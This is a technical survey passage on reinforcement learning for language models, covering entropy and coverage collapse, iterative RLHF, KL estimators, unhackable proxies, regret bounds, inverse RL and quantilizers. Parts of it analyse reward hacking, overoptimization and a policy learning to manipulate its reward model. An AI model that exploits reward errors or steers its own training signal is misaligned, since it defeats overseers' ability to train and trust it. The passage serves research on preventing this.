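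KL divergence gives only a loose bound on the coverage profile, $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)/\log(N/e)$. With a divergence of 5 nats, the bound doesn't fall to 10% until $N$ reaches about $10^{22}$. KL can even be infinite when the profile is close to zero. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.001 and happens not to occur in 500 training examples. A model fitted by maximum likelihood may give it zero probability, which makes the KL infinite, but the profile is only 0.001 for every $N$ above 1, so the loss of formal support barely affects coverage. In the graph-reasoning experiments, KL kept improving during training while the profile sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the best one to start reinforcement learning from.

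### Flat rewards

Gradients can also vanish because the policy's likely responses all score about the same. With independent logits, the squared length of the gradient is $\sum_y \pi(y)^2(r(y)-V)^2$. Replacing $\pi(y)^2$ by the larger $\pi(y)$ turns this sum into the variance of the reward under the policy. Together with gradient domination, this gives

$$\pi(y^\star)(V^\star-V) \;\le\; \|\nabla V\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r)}.$$

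A nearly deterministic policy has low reward variance under any bounded reward, so its gradient is small. If it gives one response 99.995% of the time and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gradient's length is at most 0.007. High entropy does not prevent this, because a policy that spreads its probability over a million equally wrong answers has a gradient of zero.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the upper bound to language models that write token by token. It proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the initial reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy slowly if it gives all the likely responses almost the same score.

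They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with several reward models and measuring true reward with a stronger reward model in place of human judgment. One of the training reward models ranked responses perfectly but scored them close together, with a variance of 0.11. Training with it raised true reward more slowly than training with models whose variances were between 0.31 and 0.63, even though those models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. After one pass over the data, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, but that figure comes from only a handful of reward models. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and sometimes fell.

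Xu and colleagues saw entropy per token fall close to zero during training with automatic checkers. Razin and colleagues consider near-deterministic policies a minor concern for RLHF because language models are rarely that concentrated. This is plausible for the short runs they studied, but less so for training with automatic checkers. In GRPO, when all responses in a group get the same reward, each has an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from a prompt it always gets wrong.

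### When the policy supplies the next preference data

So far the reward has been fixed. In iterative RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them and then train the policy again, so the policy's support also determines what the reward model can learn.

In the four-response example, if both responses in each comparison come from the near-deterministic policy, the new data will almost certainly not include D. If one response in each comparison comes from the original reference policy, D appears in about one comparison in 100. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) assumes the second arrangement in its analysis of preference data.

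They model the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by refitting to the policy's outputs. A policy that took the refitting into account would maximise an effective reward,

$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) - \bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla \ell(y).$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the reward model's loss on $y$, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the reward model's scores under the policy. The second term estimates how the policy's average score would change if the reward model trained on more examples of $y$. Standard training omits this term and optimizes only the current scores. The policy then exploits errors in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting data can reinforce those errors. This failure, which Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse, doesn't require low entropy.

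In a simplified version with squared error, the extra term is negative for any response that the reward model overrates, because training on that response would lower its score. Foresight can be expected to help here because a least-squares model with a free intercept gets the average right on its training data, so after refitting, the policy's average score equals its true average quality. This equality may not hold with preference data or regularisation. According to the paper, the extra term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model towards overrating them, so foresight could also encourage the policy to manipulate the reward model.

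The derivation assumes that the policy gives every response positive probability, which any softmax policy does, and that the reward model's loss is strongly convex in all its parameters. For a linear reward model with squared error, the data provide curvature only in the directions spanned by the sampled responses' features. If the policy almost always gives A, the regulariser has to supply nearly all the curvature in other directions. The theorem still applies, but the regulariser, rather than human judgment, then largely determines how the reward model scores responses unlike A. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that strong convexity fails for large neural reward models.

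Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the missing term to the policy's objective. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds, each time picking the best of eight candidate responses, and a larger model judged the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. One version beat standard training in 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but it had the advantage of using the simulated human judge to choose responses, which standard training didn't. The version without that advantage won 55% (242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties). Its one-sided p-value was 0.029, or close to 0.06 two-sided.

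In smaller experiments, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger reward model often substantially improved standard training. This fits the idea that fresh data from the policy will correct a reward model's errors if the model has enough capacity to learn the correction. The Llama experiment trained only the final layer of its reward model, so it tested the remedy under conditions that favour collapse.

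## Methods for keeping probability on alternative responses

Resetting the reference policy can slow the loss of alternatives. Most other methods change the training updates, usually to favour unlikely tokens. These methods generally try to maintain average entropy per token, but the convergence theorems require the policy to keep probability on optimal responses. A method can therefore keep entropy at its starting value and still not meet a theorem's condition.

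### Entropy bonuses

The oldest method adds $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy to the objective. When the entropy is taken over whole responses, the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the reward, so it has full support. But at $\alpha = 0.01$, a response with reward 0 can be $10^{43}$ times less likely than one with reward 1, so the entropy term guarantees little more than nonzero probability.

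Xu and colleagues tested an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient of 0.01 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 47.8%, against 45.5% for GRPO, but pass@32 on AIME 2024 was only 50.1%, against 59.8%. The bonus had the lowest pass@32 of seven methods on all four benchmarks tested. Entropy surged after about 400 steps, though the checkpoint they scored may come from before the surge. The pass@k figures need some caution because the bonus's reported pass@16 on AIME 2024 is lower than its pass@8, which can only happen for a single model through sampling error. All evaluations also used top-p sampling at 0.7, which excludes rare tokens.

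### Asymmetric clipping

GRPO usually stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the batch was sampled. DAPO raises this limit to 28% and keeps the limit on decreases at 20%. A token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. A token above 0.83 can't rise by 20%, so the change helps only less likely tokens. Xu and colleagues confirmed that the updates blocked by the upper limit would usually have raised entropy.

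Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's probability stays within these limits, the updates from one batch can't cut the entropy at any position by more than 20%. The theorem doesn't limit the total loss over many batches, and twenty batches could still cut entropy by 99%. Clipping doesn't guarantee that probabilities stay within the limits, because it removes a token's gradient outside the range but doesn't bring the token's probability back. It also has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

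Its effect also depends on numerical precision. When Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding of log-probabilities and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, the entropy of Qwen3-8B trained with DAPO rose rapidly instead of collapsing. The rounding had changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Their method, ADAPO, adjusts the upper limit between 20% and 32% to keep entropy near its starting value.

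### Reweighting tokens

Entropy falls when a policy's likely tokens also have high advantages, so several methods act on the covariance between the two. Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov, which removes the gradient from a small random share of high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov, which puts a KL penalty on the tokens with the highest covariance. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, Clip-Cov averaged 50.7% and KL-Cov 50.5%, well above GRPO's 45.5%. But GRPO with a single update per batch reached 50.1% with no entropy control, even though its entropy collapsed.

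REPO, also from Petrenko and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of the token's log-probability from its advantage. One version, REPO-D, is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus but needs only the sampled token's probability, which saves memory. The version they tested, REPO-R, uses

$$A' = A - \zeta\,|A|\log\pi(a).$$

At $\zeta = 0.05$, a correct token with probability 0.01 gets 23% more reinforcement, and a wrong one gets 23% less suppression. A token with probability 0.9 is barely affected. A controller doubles or halves $\zeta$ to keep entropy near its initial level, and can make $\zeta$ negative if entropy rises too far.

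The table shows results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over three runs. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group and makes one update per batch. The entropy changes are relative to the starting model.

| Method | AppWorld tasks completed | Entropy change | AIME 2024 accuracy | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67% | −57% | 51% | +40% |
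| GRPO with entropy bonus | 71% | +27% | not reported | not reported |
| DAPO | 73% | +298% | 43% | +519% |
| ADAPO | 78% | +102% | 46% | +198% |
| REPO-R | 73% | +7% | 49% | +117% |
| RLOO | 77% | −36% | 53% | +28% |

Every method that controls entropy beats GRPO on AppWorld. On AIME, where Petrenko and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, GRPO beats DAPO, ADAPO and REPO-R, and methods that added more entropy had lower accuracy. RLOO does well on both benchmarks without entropy control.

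Their sequential experiment is better evidence that losing alternative responses matters. They trained Qwen3-8B on either AIME problems or AppWorld, then on the other. Models first trained with GRPO learned poorly in the second stage, while those first trained with DAPO or REPO kept learning. Theory predicts this result if the first stage leaves the second with poor coverage of responses, but the experiment measured entropy rather than coverage.

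Xu and colleagues' method, on-policy entropy flow optimisation (OPEFO), estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy. If the rises in a batch add up to $U$ and the falls to $D$, it multiplies the two groups of updates by $1+\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, with

$$\lambda = \frac{D-U}{D+U}.$$

If $D = 3$ and $U = 1$, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. OPEFO averaged 52.4% on the six benchmarks, 2.3 points above single-update GRPO. Its pass@32 on AIME 2024 was 62.4% against 61.3%, a difference of about a third of a problem on a 30-problem test. The average $\lambda$ during training was only 0.001, so the opposing effects almost balanced. Fixing $\lambda$ at that value gave 49.8%, no better than single-update GRPO.

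Luo and colleagues also find that a small intervention can be enough. Their method, STARE, takes the least likely 10% of tokens in above-average responses and increases their advantage by 10% whenever average entropy falls below 0.3. Without that threshold, even a 1% increase slowed the entropy collapse, while doubling the advantage made entropy diverge. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, STARE reached 44.2% on AIME 2024, against 37.1% for their own GRPO baseline. The baseline peaked at around 1,000 steps, while STARE kept improving until 5,000 and had higher pass@32 throughout.

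None of these adjustments restores the condition that fails in coverage collapse. In the bandit that Huang, Jiang and colleagues analysed, the gradient on the best response shrinks in proportion to its probability, while REPO-R's correction grows only logarithmically as that probability falls. At a probability of one in a million, REPO-R with $\zeta = 0.05$ multiplies the advantage by 1.7, and STARE multiplies it by 1.1. Such methods can keep a response from becoming that rare, but they do little to recover one that already has.

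### Inverse-probability scaling

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* removes the factor itself. Its method divides the reward of each outcome $o$, such as a final answer, by the policy's probability of producing it, and treats that probability as a constant when taking the gradient. The expected update becomes

$$\sum_o p(o)\,\frac{r(o)}{p(o)}\,\nabla\log p(o) = \nabla\sum_o r(o)\log p(o).$$

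The right-hand side is the gradient of a new objective, which goes to minus infinity if any rewarded outcome loses all its probability. At the optimum, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. If A and D are the only correct responses, each gets 50%, whereas a weak KL penalty would leave D with 2%. But the optimum no longer maximises reward. In Huang, Jiang and colleagues' bandit with $\epsilon = 0.001$, it would give the best response only 50.1% of the time, because the second-best response's reward is almost as high.

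The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates $p(o)$ by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group. An outcome that doesn't appear gets no credit, so, ignoring GRPO's normalisation, the expected credit is $r(o)$ times the chance that the outcome appears at least once. In a group of 16, that chance is 15% for an outcome with probability 0.01 and about 1 in 60,000 for an outcome with probability $10^{-6}$. For rare outcomes the chance is proportional to $p(o)$, so the estimate brings back the factor of $p(o)$ that the method was meant to remove, and rare outcomes are the ones this factor harms most.

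The gains are large for outcomes that do appear. On HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, the paper measured how many of those answers the trained model could produce, averaged over five random seeds.

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

In a simpler grid task, the policy kept reaching both equally good destinations but still settled on a few routes to each. The same limitation applies to a math problem with one answer, because all correct solutions count as the same outcome and the scaling gives no extra credit to an unusual one.

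### Maximum-entropy RLHF

Spreading probability can also make reward hacking worse. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a length-normalised entropy bonus and trained two Pythia models on the TL;DR summaries. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the 1B model overoptimised with every entropy coefficient they tried. At $10^{-7}$ the results were reasonable, but so were those from training without the bonus. The 2.8B model never improved on its starting point, even at $5\times10^{-8}$, while a KL-penalised run did well at a learning rate twenty times as high. Entropy rose in the runs that overoptimised and fell in those that performed well.

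Entropy is a poor substitute for a KL penalty because it leaves out the penalty's bonus for responses to which the reference policy assigns high probability. In effect, the maximum-entropy objective penalises distance from a uniform distribution over all possible text, and the preference data was not sampled from that distribution.

Suppose all four responses in the running example are equally good, but the reward model overrates D by 0.3. With a regularisation coefficient of 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum produces D 17% of the time and has a coverage coefficient of 3.5. The maximum-entropy optimum produces D 87% of the time and has a coverage coefficient of 76. D makes up only one in a hundred responses in data from the reference, so the entropy bonus moves the policy towards the response on which the reward model has been corrected least.

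Minimising entropy wasn't reliable either. It prevented overoptimization in the 1B model, but in the 2.8B model it either stalled learning or failed to prevent overoptimization. Çağatan and Akgün also report that they couldn't reproduce the robustness to long training that Huang, Zhan and colleagues found for χPO, though they give few details. This failure to replicate weakens the experimental case for χPO but doesn't affect its theorem.

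### Truncated sampling

Truncated sampling methods such as top-p, top-k and min-p set some token probabilities to exactly zero, even when the policy has full support. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes min-p as dropping tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability.

Training then has to correct for the difference between the distribution that produced the data, $q$, and the current policy, $\pi$. The importance weights it uses, $\pi/q$, work only if $q$ is positive wherever $\pi$ is. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) relies on the same condition to estimate a KL divergence over a vocabulary. It computes the contributions of the most probable tokens exactly and estimates the rest by sampling. The estimate is unbiased as long as every remaining token can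 be drawn.

Suppose top-p sampling excluded token D and kept tokens A, B and C, and training has since moved the policy's probabilities for A to D to 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.20. The importance weights on the sampled tokens then average 0.80 instead of 1, and no reweighting of those samples can recover the missing 20%, which is D's probability. Errors from ignoring the truncation also accumulate over a response. If sampling keeps 99% of the probability at each step, a 1,000-token response is about 23,000 times as likely under the sampler as under the untruncated model.

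When training V3.2, DeepSeek kept the sampling masks, which record the tokens that truncation left available at each step. It applied the same masks to the current policy and rescaled the remaining probabilities. In the example, A, B and C become 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19, and the weights average 1 again. This restores the shared support that importance weighting needs, but only among the tokens that truncation left available. D still never appears, so training provides no information about whether D is good.

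Rounding can have a milder version of this effect. Petrenko and colleagues found that once a token's probability exceeds about 0.9999999, single-precision arithmetic can round the remaining probability to zero, which also makes the sampled token's gradient zero. This affected 30% to 40% of tokens in their runs, though fixing it mattered much less than their other numerical corrections.

### KL estimators

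With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for a sampled token, the two common estimators of the KL divergence are

$$K_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

Both estimators average to the reverse KL over samples from the policy, but $K_3$ does so only if the policy can still produce every token the reference can. If the policy gives zero probability to tokens whose total probability under the reference is $m$, $K_3$ is too low by $m$ on average.

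The $K_3$ estimate becomes noisy well before any probability reaches zero. Suppose the reference produces a token 10% of the time and the policy produces it once in 10,000 samples. Then $\rho$ is 1,000, $K_1$ is −6.9 and $K_3$ is 992. A batch of 1,000 samples will probably miss the token, and a batch that includes it will have a $K_3$ estimate about 1 nat higher.

An accurate estimate of KL can also produce the wrong gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared subtracting each estimator from the reward as a constant with differentiating it directly as part of the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with one update per batch.

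| Estimator | Placement | What the penalty does on average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Reward | Lowers reverse KL | Stable |
| $K_1$ | Loss | Nothing; it only adds noise | Unstable in several runs |
| $K_3$ | Reward | Lowers reverse KL but raises forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength |
| $K_3$ | Loss | Lowers forward KL at each token | Stable |

The third row follows from their gradient formula. $K_3$ is never negative, so subtracting it from the reward penalizes the policy for sampling any token whose probability differs from the reference's, including one that has become too rare. In the example, the rare token gets a penalty of 992 times $\beta$, which makes it rarer still. Forward KL has no upper limit, so this process can keep increasing it.

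Many GRPO implementations instead put $K_3$ in the loss, where its average pull on the rare token is proportional to the reference probability, 0.1, compared with about 0.0007 for $K_1$ in the reward. That should protect alternatives better, but the pull comes as a huge gradient once in 10,000 samples, and only in contexts that the policy still reaches. Because the average gradient is not that of reverse KL, theorems about reverse KL don't apply to these runs, even when their developers call the penalty reverse KL.

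Shah and colleagues found that using $K_1$ in the reward gave better models. At $\beta = 0.05$, it beat $K_3$ in the loss by a relative 6% on math tests and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. Both configurations also stabilised training on outdated samples. The experiments measured accuracy and stability, so they don't show which estimator keeps more alternative responses available.

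### Average entropy and particular responses

Average token entropy is easy to monitor, but it combines very different positions in a text. In the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), average entropy fell between training steps 140 and 220, while tokens with very high entropy became more common. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that DAPO training changed entropy mainly at positions where the base model was already uncertain. A rise in the average may therefore come from a small share of tokens, which may be unrelated to the solution of interest.

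Wu and colleagues found that ProRL raised average token entropy while its models lost far more questions than they gained. Even a perfect measurement of entropy couldn't rule this out, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which responses have them. In the four-response example, the reference policy has an entropy of 1.07 nats and gives D 1% of the time. A policy that gives A, B and C equally often never gives D, yet its entropy is higher, at 1.10 nats.

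## Safety arguments that depend on which policies or outputs are possible

Online learning needs good responses to keep some probability. Safety arguments are often about bad responses, or about which policies training could reach, and full support makes some of their guarantees harder to get.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A proxy is a reward that training maximises in place of the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls the two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward. This holds trivially if one of the rewards gives every policy the same value, or if both rank all policies identically. The remaining question is whether any other proxies are unhackable.

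Whether a proxy reward can reverse the true ranking of two policies depends on which policies are available. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can choose any set of rooms to clean, it has eight policies, and the proxy never reverses the true ranking of any two.

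Rewards that are unhackable when all policies are deterministic can become hackable when random policies are allowed. Suppose one policy cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, and another always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom 10% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 1 and 1.1, and their true rewards are 2 and 1.1. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

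Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that the only unhackable pairs of rewards are the trivial and equivalent ones whenever the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently similar to it. For a single prompt, this follows because expected reward is linear in the response probabilities. Unless two rewards increase in the same direction, some small shift of probability raises one and lowers the other. A policy with full support allows that shift whichever responses it involves, so full support is a disadvantage here.

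The theorem also applies to nearly deterministic policies. The paper considers all policies that give some action a probability of at least $\delta$ in every situation, and for any $\delta$ below 1, this set contains an open set. If the robot's second policy cleans the bedroom 0.1% of the time instead of 10%, the proxy values become 1 and 1.001, and the true values 2 and 1.001. The second policy now scores only slightly higher on the proxy, but the loss in true reward is larger than before. The theorem also applies when only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum are considered.

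For a finite set of policies, such as the exactly deterministic ones in a finite problem, Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. Along a line, every non-trivial linear reward either rises or falls throughout, so any two such rewards rank the policies in the same order or in reverse order.

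Narrowing during training doesn't make the set of policies finite, because a softmax policy never becomes exactly deterministic and training can reach a continuum of policies around any point on its path. Even with a finite set, the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and there is no particular reason to expect a reward model fitted to data to be such a proxy. An unhackable proxy can also be a poor guide because it may treat very different policies as equal, as with the robot's proxy, which gives it no reason to clean the kitchen.

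*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) obtains unhackability by considering only two policies, the reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward. Unhackability then means only that the proxy and the true reward don't rank these two policies in opposite orders. This is useful to know about a finished model, but it doesn't cover the other policies training might have produced.

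The general impossibility result is also easy to overstate, because two rewards count as hackable even if they disagree only slightly, or only about policies that training would never find. Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too restrictive.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies learned simulators of an environment and proves a similar impossibility result, which again covers nearly deterministic policies. With a more tolerant definition, it also bounds how much the simulator and the real environment can disagree about which policy is better. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the simulator's next-state probabilities are wrong by at most 0.001 in total variation, and the effective planning horizon is 10 steps. Then one policy can't beat another by more than 0.1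 in the simulator and lose to it by more than 0.1 in reality, out of a possible total reward of 10. This bound holds for every set of policies, regardless of their support or entropy. But it grows with the square of the horizon, so at 100 steps it is 10 out of a possible 100.

### From reward error to regret

Regret is the true reward lost by choosing the policy that is best under the learned reward instead of the truly best policy. Developers can't measure regret directly, but they can measure the reward model's error on test data. Whether a low error implies low regret depends on the support of those data.

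Take one prompt. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average size of the error under the test distribution $\mu$, and let $p$ be the smallest probability that $\mu$ gives any response. If $y^\star$ is truly best and $\hat y$ has the highest learned reward, then

$$r^\star(y^\star) - r^\star(\hat y) \le |e(y^\star)| + |e(\hat y)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

The first step holds because the learned reward of $\hat y$ is at least that of $y^\star$. The second holds because each of the two responses makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data. With full support, $p$ is positive, so a low enough average error keeps regret below any chosen positive level. In the four-response example, $p$ is 0.01, and an average error of 0.001 limits regret to 0.1.

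This guarantee fails if the error threshold is fixed before the data distribution, because no threshold above zero is low enough for every distribution. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, suppose the data contain a response D with probability $\varepsilon$, D has true reward 0, and all other responses have true reward 0.99. The reward model is exactly right except that it gives D a reward of 1. Its average error is $\varepsilon$ and the data have full support, but the policy that maximises the learned reward always gives D and loses 0.99. For long texts, $p$ is so small that $\varepsilon/p$ is useless without some assumption about generalisation, as with the offline coverage bounds.

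Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, prove a related bound for decisions over many steps that requires the data to cover only two policies. Their distance between rewards, called EPIC, first removes differences that can't affect which policies are optimal. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards on the data and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The regret is at most

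$$\frac{16\,K\,\|r^\star\|_2}{1-\gamma} \times \text{distance},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. $K$ is a number large enough that neither the true optimum nor the learned reward's optimum ever produces a transition more than $K$ times as often as the data do.

The constants make this standard hard to meet. In a one-step problem with $\gamma = 0$ and a reward vector of length 1, limiting regret to 0.1 requires a correlation of about 0.99998 if $K$ is 2. When one of the two optimal policies always gives D, $K$ must be 100, and the correlation has to exceed 0.99999999. The bound also depends on the learned optimum, which nobody knows in advance, and this same difficulty led offline theory to pessimism.

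Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that the EPIC bound covers only optimal policies, while training usually stops at a policy that isn't optimal. They propose distances between rewards that give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret over all pairs of policies. But these distances are zero only if both rewards rank every policy identically, so they also depend on the true reward of responses that nobody has rated.

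Simpler ways of comparing rewards fail because two rewards can be numerically almost the same and still rank all policies in opposite orders, as $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ do.

All these bounds depend on the support of the data, not on that of the trained policy.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent values from what it does. This requires the agent's own policy to give every action positive probability, so the inference may fail when that policy is nearly deterministic.

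*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes how little a deterministic policy reveals about an agent's reward. If the agent always takes the same action in a given situation, that action's reward could exceed the others' by 0.001 or by 1,000. The ranking of the other actions is unknown, and a reward that makes all actions equally good would also fit the behaviour. Gleave and colleagues give an example where this would matter, in which a user ranks three destinations and an agent learns the right favourite but swaps the other two. The agent always goes to the favourite, so its behaviour looks perfect until the favourite becomes unavailable and it chooses the worst destination.

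Now suppose the agent maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times entropy. As in the algebra behind DPO, every action then has positive probability, and the frequencies reveal the sizes of the reward differences. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with such a policy are exactly

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')],$$

where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next one and $v$ can be any function of the state. For a single decision, this determines the reward up to a constant. Over many steps, one number per state remains free, because an action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads. Observing the same agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve this. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the formula for policies that change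 over time, and it too requires every action to have positive probability.

A nearly deterministic agent satisfies that requirement, but in practice an observer learns little from its actions. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, there are two actions, and an observer sees the same one 10,000 times. With 95% confidence, the other action's probability is below about 3 in 10,000, so the reward gap is at least 0.81, but the observations put no upper limit on it.

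Developers can read a language model's tiny probabilities directly, but to infer rewards from them, they must assume that training reached the regularised optimum. When A and B were equally good, exact gradient steps moved the odds of A over B from 5:3 to 5:1. An observer who assumed a KL-penalised optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ would wrongly conclude that A's reward was 0.11 higher than B's.

Learning from human comparisons also depends on noise in people's choices. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is better only if the prize is worth more than 10. People who always choose the better outcome will choose the prize over 0 and 0 over the loss whether the prize is worth 1 or 100, so their choices don't reveal which action is better.

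Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer a prize worth 1 to the safe outcome 73% of the time and a prize worth 3 about 95% of the time, so how often they choose a prize indicates its value. But near the decision point, their choices contain almost no noise. People would choose the safe outcome over a prize worth 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a prize worth 11 about once in 60,000, so telling those prizes apart takes tens of thousands of comparisons.

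Noisy choices alone are also not sufficient. *Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper, warns that choice data can support any conclusion under suitable assumptions about the noise. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for preference data. It models the log-odds of a choice as the reward gap times the rater's attention, plus a default tendency to pick one option. An 80% preference has log-odds of 1.39, which could reflect a reward gap of 1.39 with full attention, a gap of 2.77 with half the attention, or no gap and a strong default. More comparisons of the same kind can't separate these explanations.

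### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how far optimisation can go. It starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by proxy reward, and samples from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor, presents this as a compromise between imitating people and maximising a flawed objective.

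The guarantee follows from one property. A quantilizer never takes an action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base does, so for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

Nobody has to know what the cost is, as long as the base rarely incurs it. Suppose the base causes some harm once in a million actions:

| Fraction kept, $q$ | Limit on cost | Harm at most |
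|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times the base | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million times | no limit |

In the last row, every action in the top millionth could be harmful. Stronger selection increases proxy reward and weakens the guarantee at the same rate.

The base has to give positive probability to every action the quantilizer might take. Carey (2019) states in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if a strategy sometimes takes an action the base never takes, its possible loss is unlimited, because the base's good record is no evidence about that action. The quantilizer itself doesn't need full support, and the bound holds even though it gives zero probability to most of the base's actions.

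The guarantee weakens as a policy concentrates its probability on fewer outputs. A policy that always gives D has the same limit as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, and one that always gives the 200-token response from the length calculation has a limit of 1.4 billion times the base cost. Carey notes that when actions form a continuum, any strategy that always picks a single action has no guarantee. This includes strategies that choose the action by maximising a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations.

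Repetition can have the same effect. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a language model quantilized each token separately with $q = 0.9$, which looks very cautious, a 200-token response could still become 1.4 billion times as likely as under the base distribution, because each token can multiply the probability by up to $1/0.9$.

The guarantee also assumes that the proxy mainly omits harms. Carey shows that if the proxy can omit unlimited harms and unlimited benefits, only pure imitation has a guaranteed level of performance. If the omitted harm is limited, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than anything in between.

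Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, training them to imitate the best human demonstrations as ranked by a flawed proxy. In all three, agents that maximised the proxy exploited its flaws and achieved lower true scores than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did much better than plain imitation on a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

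### KL limits to an imitator

Quantilizers and KL penalties protect against harm only if the base policy is safe. In practice, the base is usually a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

Suppose a trusted person never does X, while an imitator trained on that person does X 1% of the time. The imitator's training objective, the KL divergence from the person to the imitator, is only 0.01 nats. Now consider a policy identical to the imitator. The KL divergence from this policy to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from it to the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes does X and the person never does. Two policies can therefore each have a small KL divergence to the same reference without having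 a small divergence from one to the other.

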